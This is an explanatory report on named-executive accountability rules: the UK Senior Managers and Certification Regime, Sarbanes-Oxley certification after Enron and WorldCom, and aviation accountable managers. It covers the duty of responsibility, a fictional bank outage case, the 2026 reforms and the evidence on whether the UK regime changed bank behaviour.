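# Named accountable executives in finance and aviation, and whether the idea could work for AI developers

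## Why some rules name a responsible executive

Most business regulation puts duties on the company alone, so when something goes wrong the company pays the fine and its shareholders bear the cost. A named-executive regime keeps the company liable but also makes an identified senior person answerable to a regulator or court for a defined matter. Three well-established examples cover UK financial firms, the accounts of companies that sell shares to the public in the United States, and aviation organisations such as airlines and repair shops.

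Such rules respond to cases in which an organisation does serious harm, a great many people had some part in it, and investigators cannot show that any senior person was at fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, an article first printed in 1980, Thompson (2014) argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole, both distorted what responsibility means, and that it was better to judge each person by what that person caused and willed.

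Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase tends to conflate. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Suppose a bank sells worthless insurance to thousands of customers. One manager set the sales bonus, another approved the product, and a compliance officer approved the sales script. Each may be slightly at fault, but nobody answers for the outcome as a whole.

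A well-designed rule gives the named executive a task in advance. If the task is to make sure that sales incentives do not reward mis-selling, and the executive never looked at the incentives, the failure is the executive's own, regardless of who made the sales. A rule that punished the executive for anything that went wrong below would simply blame whoever is on top, which is the answer Thompson rejected.

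### Bank leaders who pleaded ignorance

The clearest official account of the problem comes from the UK. In 2012 Parliament appointed a commission of ten members from both Houses to examine banking after the financial crisis and the Libor scandal, in which bank staff manipulated a benchmark interest rate. The state had by then rescued several banks, with a cash outlay that peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame mostly by claiming ignorance. When they could not, they said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual could be at fault. The Commission called this second argument the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it.

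The plea of ignorance is the more troubling of the two because, if regulators can punish only executives who knew about misconduct, an executive is safer not knowing. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought that senior bankers had understood this, and wrote that they "promptly donned the blindfolds". But it was less certain about their motive when it described their grasp of the front line as poor, "perhaps deliberately" so. Its examples are bad even if the ignorance was not deliberate. Some senior executives did not know that their own banks' pay schemes gave branch staff strong reasons to mis-sell.

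The British case is instructive because the UK already had rules about individual bankers. Under the Approved Persons Regime, regulators vetted people before they took up certain posts, and could fine or ban them afterwards. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the regime served mostly to control who could enter those posts. Nobody had to define what an approved person was responsible for once in the job, so after a failure regulators had no specific duty that they could say the person had neglected. Coverage was also patchy, and many of those involved in the Libor scandal fell outside the regime. Regulators seldom overcame the protection that collective responsibility gave individuals, which the Commission called an "accountability firewall".

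The Commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere." It proposed that each bank assign every key activity and risk to a specific senior individual, who would formally accept responsibility for it. Boards and committees could still make decisions, and executives could still delegate work, but the assigned individual would remain responsible.

### Enron and WorldCom

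The American rules grew out of false accounts. Enron, an energy trader, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, after using off-the-books partnerships to hide close to $1 billion of debt. It was the largest filing in US history at the time. Beltran (2002) reported for CNN/Money that Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's chief executive until August 2001, told a House committee on February 7, 2002, that he knew nothing of partnerships used to hide debt. Later that month, a Senate committee asked him about the rule that a company may not use its own shares to book a gain or avoid a loss. Skilling replied several times, "I am not an accountant," and said that he had relied on the auditors, Arthur Andersen (Beltran, 2002).

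Others at the company gave a different account. In the Senate hearing transcript, *Collapse of the Enron Corporation* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2005), Senator Ron Wyden lists people who said that they had warned Skilling or that he knew, including a former treasurer and the chief risk officer. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, says in the same transcript that she had found that a group of Enron-linked entities owed the company more than $700 million and had almost nothing to pay it with. She did not tell Skilling because she believed that doing so would end her job there. Executives can therefore remain ignorant of problems because they avoid finding out or because people at their company are afraid to tell them.

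At the same hearing, Senator Jean Carnahan told Skilling that if he had not understood Enron's condition, he would have to explain why he had missed "things that any diligent CEO would have understood". Unlike an accusation of lying, this charge would hold even if Skilling's denial were entirely true.

WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed a few months later. Its largest expense was the fees it paid to use other companies' networks. Over five quarters, its accountants recorded roughly $3.8 billion of these fees as investment instead of current costs, which made profits look far higher than they were. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, testified at his trial that he had never believed any of the published figures were wrong. His lawyers blamed the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who had pleaded guilty and testified against Ebbers. A jury convicted Ebbers on all nine counts in March 2005,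 and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Much of the damage to Ebbers's defence came from his own testimony. Judge Winter (2006), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Bernard J. Ebbers*, upheld the conviction and noted that Ebbers admitted going to meetings about the network fees and reading revenue reports. He had also thrown away a regular budget report unread and signed documents, including the company's annual reports, without reading them in full.

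Ordinary fraud law was enough to imprison Ebbers, whose offences came before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a jury convicted Skilling too, in 2006. But the WorldCom case still left a reason for a new law, because the verdict was hard to get even for deliberate fraud. There was "little hard evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud Verdict Is Ominous for Toppled CEOs*, partly because Ebbers avoided e-mail. Prosecutors needed the finance chief as a witness, the trial took seven weeks, and the jurors deliberated for eight days before concluding that a man who received so many financial reports must have known. The same charges would have failed against a chief executive who ought to have known about the fraud but did not.

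Congress acted before the trials. On March 7, 2002, President George W. Bush proposed that chief executives personally attest each quarter that their companies' disclosures were fair. The Senate Banking Committee took up the idea and extended it to chief financial officers. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 107-205*, the committee reasoned that management should be responsible for what a company tells investors, and that poor procedures for monitoring results had contributed to the recent failures. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on July 15, three weeks after WorldCom disclosed its fraud. Ten days later, in the Congressional Record's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002--Conference Report* (2002), Senator Paul Sarbanes said the final text would require the two officers to certify the accounts under threat of potentially severe punishment.

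The President's version covered only information "of which the CEO is aware", so an officer who had learned very little could sign it honestly. The enacted law also makes the certifying officers responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to bring the information to them.

### Responsibility, liability and degrees of fault

This section distinguishes between responsibility, accountability and liability, which people use almost interchangeably in everyday English. A person is responsible for a task, as the head of mortgage lending at a bank is responsible for making sure staff check borrowers' incomes. A person is accountable to someone, such as a board or a regulator, who can demand an explanation and judge it. A person or company is liable if they can face a legal consequence, such as a fine, a ban, an order to pay compensation or a prison sentence. Each can exist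 without the others. The head of lending may be responsible for the checks for years without anyone asking about them. A government minister is accountable to a parliament for a failed programme but usually faces no legal penalty for it. A company is often liable for something when none of its managers is.

Liability normally depends on fault, which the law grades by a person's state of mind. A finance chief who signs accounts that overstate revenue by $100 million, for example, is normally more at fault if they knew the figure was wrong.

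- Negligence means falling short of the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. The finance chief had no idea that the figure was wrong, but a competent one would have checked the contracts behind it.
- Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. The finance chief had read a warning that the revenue might not be real, and signed anyway.
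- Knowledge means being aware that the thing is so. The finance chief knew that the revenue was invented.

Fraud generally also requires an intention to deceive. American courts extend knowledge to include what they call conscious avoidance. Under the test that Winter applied to Ebbers, jurors may treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The test does not cover an executive who was merely careless or whose staff kept quiet.

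An executive's liability depends heavily on the grade of fault a regime requires. If the law requires knowledge, an executive who really didn't know about a problem has a complete defence, but under a negligence standard that ignorance may itself be the fault. The negligence standard can therefore make honest people liable, and a regulator looking back at a disaster will find it easy to say what a careful manager would have noticed.

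Regimes often require a lower grade of fault for fines and bans than for prison. Under the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' proposal, after successful action against a bank, the relevant executives would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure, or face possible penalties themselves. That is close to a negligence test, though it unusually puts the burden of proof on the executive. For prison, the Commission wanted proof of recklessness. The American certification regime has a similar split. *Unflexed Muscle*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by two legal scholars, interprets the civil rule as covering negligent as well as intentional conduct. The Act's criminal penalties apply only to an officer who knew that the report fell short.

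### A map, a signature and a budget

The UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) grew out of the 2013 Commission's work. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversee it. Its distinctive feature is that it maps who is responsible for what. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms keep a single document showing how the statements fit together.

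The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each sign a certification that goes with the company's periodic reports. The law identifies the signers by job title, so the company cannot choose whom to name.

Aviation rules hold the person who controls the budget accountable. An airline or maintenance organisation must have an accountable manager (called an "accountable executive" in international and US rules) with the authority to finance the work and have it carried out to the required standard. The reasoning is that a safety manager who can only request money cannot properly be held responsible for a shortage of it.

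### The four working parts

Different as they are, the three regimes share four working parts: a named person, a duty, a record and a sanction.

The named person has to hold real power, or the company can put forward someone junior to take the blame. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards saw this risk and asked that formal responsibilities follow "the realities of power and influence" inside a bank. Aviation rules address it by requiring the named person to have authority over the budget.

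The duty sets out in advance what that person has to do. It was the part most obviously missing from the old Approved Persons Regime. It was limited in America too, because although Ebbers's name was already on WorldCom's annual reports, it was the later Sarbanes-Oxley Act that required executives to certify specific statements when they signed.

Without a record of who was in charge of what, such as a map of responsibilities or a signed certificate, an investigator has to work it out years later from memories and from colleagues who have their own reasons to talk. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards also wanted departing executives to write a handover note for their successors, explaining how they had met their responsibilities and which problems remained, so that neither could later blame the other for a problem left unresolved.

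Most sanctions are milder than prison, though prison attracts more attention. Regulators can fine a person, restrict their work or bar them from the industry. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must also hand back bonuses and profits on share sales from the twelve months after the company published the false figures.

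## How the UK regime assigns each part of a bank to one person

The SMCR designates certain jobs at a bank as senior management functions. Anyone who takes one up, apart from a short-term stand-in, needs a regulator's approval and becomes a senior manager with personal legal duties. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), the main guidance for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms, lists twenty of these functions. The PRA oversees the safety and soundness of such firms, while the FCA oversees how they treat customers and markets, so some appointments need approval from both regulators and others only from the FCA.

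### Roles and responsibilities

Fourteen of the twenty functions are executive jobs, such as chief executive, chief risk officer, head of internal audit and head of operations. Three of the fourteen exist only for credit unions or for the UK branches of foreign banks. The other six belong to non-executive directors, who sit on the board without managing the business. They are the chair, the senior independent director (who leads the assessment of the chair's performance) and the heads of four board committees.

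Every bank must have a chief executive, a finance chief and a chair, and these must be three different people. A bank needs approval for the other functions only if someone performs them, although other rules require large banks, for example, to have a risk committee and therefore someone to chair it. The head of a business area becomes a senior manager if the area has at least £10 billion in assets and brings in more than a fifth of the firm's or its group's revenue.

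The PRA wants the person approved for each area to be the most senior one in it. A bank cannot put forward the head of its equities desk if that person reports to a head of wholesale banking. An executive at a foreign headquarters who makes decisions about how the UK bank runs its business will probably need approval too, unless they have delegated them to a senior manager in the UK. Since April 2026 the same has applied to a controlling shareholder who directs the bank's executives from day to day. An investor who only attends board meetings as a non-executive normally falls outside this requirement.

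Each function carries a responsibility that nobody can remove from it. The head of internal audit, for example, is responsible for internal audit even if the bank assigns that person nothing else. A bank must also divide a list of prescribed responsibilities among its senior managers. The PRA sets thirty, covering matters such as capital, funding, the plan for surviving a crisis and compliance with the rules on outsourcing. The FCA adds two, on financial crime and on looking after clients' assets. Some apply only to certain kinds of firm, and a bank with assets of £250 million or less has only nine to assign.

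Two managers may share a prescribed responsibility but may not divide it, so each answers for all of it. If the finance chief and the chief risk officer share responsibility for the bank's regulatory reporting, neither can say that an error fell in the other's half. The chief operations function, which covers internal operations and technology, is an exception among the functions because it can be split. Banks often have equally senior executives for operations and technology, and the PRA lets up to three people divide the function, provided that together they cover all of it.

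The prescribed list leaves out much of what a bank does, so each manager must also record any other business area they run, such as payment services or human resources, and any major project they lead. Such projects would normally include an overhaul of the bank's computer systems or repairs that a regulator has demanded.

### The statement and the map

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out all of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority suggests up to 300 words for each responsibility and warns that much less will probably give too little detail, except at small and simple firms. The statement should explain what the person is responsible for, not how they do it. It should not read like a generic job description or include so many caveats that the responsibility becomes unclear. A bank may add its own responsibilities, but it may not use them to weaken the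 prescribed ones.

The responsibilities map puts the statements together. It has to show which decisions the board keeps for itself, why any responsibility is shared, and who reports to whom, including people and committees abroad. There is no template, so a small bank might manage with an organisation chart and a few pages of text, while a large international group has to explain how its committees in several countries affect the UK firm.

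The regulators use both documents to compare a candidate's experience with the responsibilities the candidate would take on. This is a more exact test than asking whether someone is generally suited to banking. After a failure, the same documents help the regulators find the manager in charge.

### Who may hold the job

A senior manager must be "fit and proper". UK Parliament's *Financial Markets* (2026), a written answer from the Treasury, describes a test that includes honesty, integrity and reputation, and may take account of criminal convictions. The test also covers competence. The bank assesses the person before it applies to the regulators, and must repeat the assessment every year. The regulators can refuse an application, and can later ban a person who turns out to be unfit.

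The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that the regulator's median time to decide an approval case fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. The legal limit is three months.

Below the senior managers is a much larger group, the certified staff, whose jobs could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. They include traders and mortgage advisers. Their employer, rather than a regulator, must certify every year that each of them is fit and proper. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms with many certified staff complained of thousands of individual assessments a year, and several thought the certificate had become a formality.

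The conduct rules apply more widely still, to almost everyone except ancillary staff such as caterers and cleaners. They require people to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with the regulators. Senior managers must also keep their part of the business under effective control, see that it complies with regulation, delegate only to suitable people and supervise them, and give the regulators any information they would reasonably expect to receive. Firms must train staff in the rules and report disciplinary action over breaches.

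### The duty of responsibility

A senior manager can be guilty of misconduct in three ways: by breaking a conduct rule, by being knowingly concerned in the firm's breach of a requirement, or under what regulators call the duty of responsibility. The duty matters most for the executive who pleads ignorance, because it does not depend on what the executive knew. As the Prudential Regulation Authority sets it out, the regulator has to find four things:

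1. The person is or was a senior manager at the firm.
2. The firm broke a relevant regulatory requirement, or is still breaking it.
3. At the time, the person was responsible for managing an activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it.

There is rarely much dispute about the first element. The second requires that the bank broke a rule. A bank can lose a great deal of money, or leave its customers without service for a day, without breaking any rule, and the duty then does not apply. The breach need not be serious, but the regulator must still think that action against the individual is appropriate, and the seriousness of the breach affects that judgment.

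The statements and the map are meant to settle the third element. The manager must also have been responsible at the time of the breach, so one who took over the area in June does not answer under the duty for a breach that ended in May. The regulator may find several managers responsible for the same activity and pursue one, some or all of them. If a committee took the decision, each senior manager on it answers for their own contribution, so far as the matter lay within their responsibilities. This addresses the claim bankers had made to the Commission that everyone was party to the decision.

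Most contested cases are likely to depend on the fourth element, whether the manager took reasonable steps. This test is close to the negligence standard. A manager who took reasonable steps has not breached the duty, even if the steps failed.

#### Who has to prove it

The regulator has to prove all four elements, including the last. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted executives to have to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, and Parliament wrote a version of this into the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, but it never took effect. In October 2015, about five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would replace the reversed burden with the present duty.

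The Treasury was by then planning to extend the regime from banks to nearly all authorised financial firms, many of them very small, and it considered a reversed burden of proof disproportionate for managers across the industry. Lawyers had also questioned whether making people prove their innocence was compatible with the right to a fair hearing. Critics in Parliament suspected instead that the banks had successfully lobbied against the rule.

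Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said that the change was one of process and not of substance. He was right about the standard of behaviour, because the manager has to take the same steps either way. But the burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a manager recalls warning a colleague about a fault, the colleague does not remember it, and nobody kept a note. With a reversed burden the manager would probably lose on that point, whereas under current law the regulator probably would. A reversed burden would have given executives a strong reason to keep records of everything, which might have improved supervision or might only have created more paperwork.

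#### What counts as reasonable steps

The PRA declines to set minimum standards or safe harbours, so no list of actions guarantees that a manager is in the clear. The FCA's approach is to ask what a competent manager would have done in the same job at the time, without the benefit of hindsight. Among the things the regulators weigh are:

- how long the manager had been in the role, and how much time there was to act (the two factors that the Prudential Regulation Authority cites in connection with temporary stand-ins);
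- the size and complexity of the business;
- what the manager knew, or ought to have known, about the problem;
- whether the manager obtained proper information about the area and questioned it;
- whether the manager had good grounds for delegating a task, and checked on it afterwards;
- whether the manager took expert advice where it was needed;
- whether the area had enough people and money;
- whether the manager raised concerns with colleagues or the board and followed them up;
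- what the manager did once the breach came to light.

When two people share a function, the PRA may also consider how they divided the work in practice. It gives the example of a wholesale bank with two heads of equal rank, one focused on equities and the other on bonds and currencies. Both are accountable for the entire division, but after a breach in equities the regulator may judge their steps differently.

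The factors can conflict, and the PRA gives them no weights. For example, a new manager in a badly run department has had little time to act but good reason to examine closely what they inherited. Leaving the factors unweighted makes the test flexible enough to be fair, but it also makes it difficult for managers to know in advance how much they must do to meet it.

### An invented case: a payments outage

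Suppose a fictional bank, Tarn Bank, pays a cloud company to run its payments system. One Friday the supplier installs a faulty update. The backup system does not take over, branch staff have no manual procedure, and 400,000 customers cannot make payments until Sunday.

Tarn has split the chief operations function between three executives. The chief operating officer covers internal operations and the plan for keeping the business going in an emergency, the chief information officer covers technology, and the chief procurement officer covers outsourcing, including the prescribed responsibility for complying with the outsourcing rules. The PRA would accept this split only if the three are equally senior. If the procurement and information officers reported to the chief operating officer, the chief operating officer should hold the function alone.

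The outage alone does not put anyone in breach of the duty. But suppose investigators find that Tarn broke two requirements by not properly monitoring the supplier, which had suffered three shorter failures that spring, and by not testing its emergency arrangements since moving to the cloud eight months earlier.

If Tarn wrote its documents well, the procurement officer's statement names the payments supplier in its list of services the officer oversees. The information officer's statement includes testing backup systems, whether the bank or a supplier runs them, and the chief operating officer's includes the emergency plan. The first breach then leads to the procurement officer, and the second to the other two. The non-executive chair of the risk committee is an unlikely target, because the PRA cites management's failure to monitor an outsourced service as an example of when it would look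 to the executives.

The regulator still has to show what each of the three failed to do, and the documents are of little help with this. If the procurement officer read the supplier's monthly reports, asked in writing for a test of the backup, and took the matter to the risk committee when the supplier refused, that is a strong defence, even though the monitoring of the supplier was poor overall. The information officer has a weak defence if they heard in March that a test was "scheduled" and never asked for the result. If the chief operating officer asked the information officer twice whether the backup worked and received a written assurance both times, fair-minded people could disagree about whether it was reasonable to rely on a colleague's word after three failures in one spring.

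Now suppose Tarn wrote its documents badly. The information officer is responsible for "technology operated by the bank", the procurement officer for "negotiating and managing supplier contracts", and the chief operating officer for "business continuity, excluding IT recovery". None of these descriptions covers the recovery of a system that a supplier operates, which is what failed.

Managers may still be held accountable despite the gap. Tarn was allowed to split the function only if the three parts covered operations and technology completely, and a manager cannot use the wording of a statement to narrow a responsibility that comes with the function. The PRA can also look beyond the documents, and might ask who chaired the meetings on recovery or whom the engineers went to when the backup had problems. Some of the prescribed responsibilities are for running the regime itself, and whoever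 holds them may have to explain how the bank came to have a map with this gap. But much of this work means slowly reconstructing who was responsible from e-mails and memories, which the documents were supposed to make unnecessary, and the regulator has to prove its conclusion.

Even when statements are well drafted, their timing can leave the regulators without a record of who was responsible on a given day. Suppose Tarn moved the outsourcing responsibility from the procurement officer to the chief operating officer in May, and then to the information officer in August. Since April 2026 a bank has normally had up to six months to send the regulators a revised statement, and if there are several changes it only has to send the last version. Tarn could therefore file new statements in October that never show the chief operating officer in charge of outsourcing, even though that officer was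 in charge on the day of the outage. The PRA expects the bank to update its allocation of prescribed responsibilities promptly and to document the change internally, so the bank's own files should show who was in charge, but the regulator would have to ask for them.

### The reforms of 2026

That six-month window is part of a larger effort by the government and both regulators to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. They are doing it in two stages because the regulators could change their own rules straight away, but much of the regime is written into an Act of Parliament.

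Most of the first stage took effect on April 24, 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), and other parts followed in July and September. The change banks had asked for most concerns sudden vacancies. A firm could already let an unapproved person fill a senior role for 12 weeks if the vacancy was temporary or unforeseen, but it had to find a candidate and get approval within that time. Now it only has to apply within the 12 weeks, and the stand-in may continue until the regulator decides. Several firms wanted 24 weeks or more, but the Prudential Regulation Authority refused because it thought banks ought to plan for successors and a longer period might become the norm. In return for the extra time, stand-ins must now obey the senior managers' conduct rules.

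The other first-stage changes are smaller. Based on FCA (2026) figures, ending duplicate certificates for people who hold overlapping roles should remove about 15% of certification roles. For the firms it supervises, the FCA also raised many of the size thresholds for stricter requirements by 30%. *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW, adds that firms may now e-mail certificates and combine the annual check with an ordinary staff appraisal.

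The second stage goes much further, and it depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill. As HM Treasury describes its plans, four things would change:

- Approval: the regulators could let firms fill some senior roles by checking the candidate themselves and notifying the regulator. For the roles that still need approval, the legal time limit would fall from three months to two.
- Certification: the requirement to certify staff, including the annual renewal, would disappear from the Act. The regulators could put something lighter in their own rulebooks.
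- Statements of responsibilities: the detailed provisions in the Act would go, and the regulators would decide what a statement must contain and when a firm must update it.
- Conduct rules: the rules would remain, but the Act would no longer require firms to train staff in them or report breaches. Again the regulators could set their own requirements.

The regulators published their proposals for using these powers on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that formal certification would end for these people, who hold about 261,000 certified roles. Their employers would still have to check that they were competent and suitable. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them, which implies a present cost of roughly £430 million. If that estimate is right, the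 regulators would meet the target of halving the burden while leaving most of the accountability rules for senior managers unchanged.

The core of the regime would stay. A senior manager whom the firm had only notified to the regulator would have the same duty of responsibility, and have to follow the same conduct rules, as one whom the regulator had approved. The regulators could still insist on approving appointments at a particular firm, and would keep their powers to discipline managers.

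The case for the reforms rests largely on what firms told the Treasury. The Treasury received 58 responses, and the respondents it names are mostly financial companies and their trade associations. They are well placed to know what the paperwork costs, but they also have an interest in reducing it. A minority of respondents worried that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from group headquarters if no regulator had to approve them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* made a similar complaint about the October proposals. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and is relying on firms' checks and senior managers' duties to compensate.

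That choice has some merit, because giving up some control over entry, which was most of what the old Approved Persons Regime offered, does less damage than giving up clear responsibilities would. The change to statements therefore matters more. Little is lost if the regulators use their new freedom only to stop firms refiling a document whenever a reporting line changes. But if the statements become vaguer, the regulators will find it harder to prove that a particular manager was in charge, which they must do in every case under the duty.

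Parliament is still considering the Bill. The government introduced it in the House of Lords on May 19, 2026, and the Lords examined it in detail over six days, ending in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Bill concludes Lords committee stage* (2026). Report stage, at which the Lords could amend it again, came next. The Bill must also go through all its stages in the House of Commons, and the two Houses must agree on any amendments, before it can become law, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The regulators are taking comments on their own proposals until January 22, 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second half, if the Bill passes in time.

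## Whether the UK regime changed how banks behave

The SMCR has changed how banks divide and record responsibility. Most people who work under it say it has improved behaviour too, though many have an incentive to say so. Nobody has shown whether it has reduced misconduct, reckless lending or bank failures, and the way the UK introduced it makes this very hard to find out.

### What firms say

The fullest review is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In 2019 and 2020 the regulator examined its own records, interviewed practitioners, advisers and supervisors, and sent a survey to 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. At each firm, the senior manager responsible for implementing the regime answered one part of the survey, and the staff who administer it answered the other.

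Of the senior managers, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully changed the industry for the better, as did 96% of the administrators. A smaller share of the managers (83%) had seen improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, while 14% had seen no change. The 83% figure is probably the better guide, because managers know their own offices better than the industry.

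That figure is still very high, but there are reasons to discount it. The PRA was asking firms it supervises about its own rules, and it advised some caution for this reason. The managers who replied were also responsible for making the regime work at their firms, so they were partly assessing their own work. The sample size matters less. *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid's article for a professional body, points out that the sample was less than a tenth of some 1,500 financial institutions, but 120 replies from a balanced group of 140 firms are enough to learn what such managers are willing to tell the PRA.

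Other pollsters got lower numbers. About a year after the regime began, the consultancy Duff & Phelps polled nearly 200 senior finance executives. FF News' *Increased Personal Liability has been good for the UK Financial Services* reports that 55% thought the effect had been positive and 15% negative. Compliance Monitor's *Investment bankers show support for Senior Managers Regime* describes a similar-sized poll by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, in which 71% were positive. The polls asked different people different questions, so the gap does not prove that firms flatter their regulator, but some of the 94% might well have answered differently if someone else had asked.

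Ordinary bank staff are less positive about the change than senior managers are. The Banking Standards Board asks employees of its member firms every year whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong. According to the PRA, 58% agreed in 2016, the year the regime began, and 66% in 2019. Most of these employees had no personal stake in defending the regime, which makes the increase more believable. But the survey expanded to a wider group of staff over those years, and without figures from before 2016 we can't tell whether the percentage was already rising.

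The government's later reviews invited firms to suggest what to cut from the regime. The regulators received 140 responses to a discussion paper in 2023. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that 88% of respondents agreed that the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account, 82% thought that individual accountability supported good conduct and the soundness of firms, and 75% thought that the fitness tests helped firms appoint qualified people. HM Treasury found a similar consensus in its own call for evidence that year. Firms complained about slow approvals and about having to certify people such as junior traders, who they thought posed little risk. But they mostly wanted to keep named senior managers even when the government was offering to reduce firms' obligations, which counts in the regime's favour.

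Certification had far fewer defenders, and a large majority of respondents to the 2025 consultation wanted to take it out of the Act. The small minority who defended it told HM Treasury that it supports a culture of accountability among staff below the senior managers, and that standards would vary without a legal duty, particularly at smaller firms. Some respondents also worried that firms would relax their oversight of staff who deal with customers.

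The majority mainly argued that there is no clear evidence that certification improves accountability or protects consumers. This is true, but nobody has measured how the more popular parts of the regime affect consumers either. The better argument against certificates is that they take a lot of staff time and mostly repeat checks that firms already document.

### What banks do differently

Answers about procedures are easier to trust than answers about culture, because a manager can check whether the bank has a handover process. In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between staff, 85% said it had improved training in compliance and ethics, and 79% said it had made the board's responsibilities clearer. Only 17% thought it had helped them retain staff, so respondents were not simply agreeing with every statement.

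Independent researchers Hickman and Brener heard much the same when they interviewed senior industry insiders eight years after the regime began. In *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), some interviewees described more professional behaviour and clearer records of how their firms made decisions. The journal version, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), reports that all the participants appeared to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but that they disagreed about whether culture had.

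Most of this evidence still comes from asking people. For its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, the FCA interviewed 45 people from banks, trade associations and other regulatory bodies, according to PAM Insight's *Senior managers regime sparked fear among staff*. Worksmart's *FCA’s SMCR Stocktake Report* notes that the FCA did not check their answers against the banks' documents.

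The regulators have also changed their own habits. In its letters to firms after important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager is responsible for dealing with a risk that supervisors have identified. About 70% of its supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A supervisor who wants a bank to repair its computer systems can now ask one person about progress, and ask the same person again six months later.

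There is much less sign that firms discipline their own senior managers. A firm must notify the regulators when it formally warns, suspends or dismisses someone, or cuts their pay, for breaking a conduct rule. In roughly the first four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, who held about 7,850 roles between them, and 104 about certified staff. Yet 94% of the firms in its survey said the regime had, at least occasionally, helped them hold individuals to account. Perhaps senior managers rarely broke the rules, or firms dealt with them through appraisals and private conversations that they did not have to report. Some firms may also have failed to report what they should have. The PRA thought the number of notifications looked modest, but could not say what number would be right.

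Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut someone's bonus or other variable pay. But the rules allowing such cuts are older than the SMCR, and the PRA found no clear sign that the new regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent.

A few banks tried to avoid the regime. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* describes attempts to "juniorise" positions, so that several managers could each claim to report to someone more senior. The article's source said that regulators knew about this and pushed back, and that the practice was not widespread.

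### Misconduct, risk and bank failures

The PRA judged the regime's success by criteria such as whether firms had allocated responsibilities clearly, whether they used the regime for their own purposes, and whether supervisors also used it. It did not try to measure whether the regime had made banks safer or fairer to their customers, and a bank could do well on all these criteria and still mis-sell insurance.

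Better outcomes would also be hard to credit to the SMCR, because it arrived alongside much larger reforms. UK Finance's *SMCR*, an article by the banks' trade association, notes that banks came to hold ten times as much of the highest-quality capital as before the crisis, and twice as many assets they could quickly turn into cash. A bank with that much more capital is less likely to fail, whoever runs its lending. Regulators had also begun making banks delay bonuses, so that banks could withhold the money if a decision turned out badly.

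Researchers would normally deal with this by comparing banks under the regime with similar banks outside it, but the SMCR covered every UK bank from the same month, March 2016. Insurers joined in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later, but neither group is a good comparison for banks. Senior people at insurers were already under a similar regime between 2016 and 2018. The other firms, such as fund managers and financial advisers, are in very different businesses from banks, and the pandemic began within months of their joining.

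This probably explains why there is so little statistical research. No published study appears to compare covered and uncovered banks, or to measure misconduct before and after 2016 while separating the effect of the SMCR from that of the other reforms. There is therefore no reliable estimate of whether the regime has an effect or how large it is.

The closest studies measure something other than bank behaviour. *Assessing the impact of regulatory reforms on the market value* measures changes in the share prices of the four largest UK retail banks around three stages in the passage of the 2013 Act that created the regime. The same Act made large banks separate their retail business from their investment banking, so a change in price could be a response to that. Even if the regime's effect could be isolated, it would show only what investors expected to happen to profits.

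*Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* (Agarwal and Muckley, 2022) studied share prices after UK regulators took enforcement action. Prices fell noticeably at the punished firms and at comparable firms, but did not react significantly when the regulator targeted an individual. Investors apparently don't see an individual's punishment as important news about the company. Punishing an individual could still frighten other executives, but share prices would not show that.

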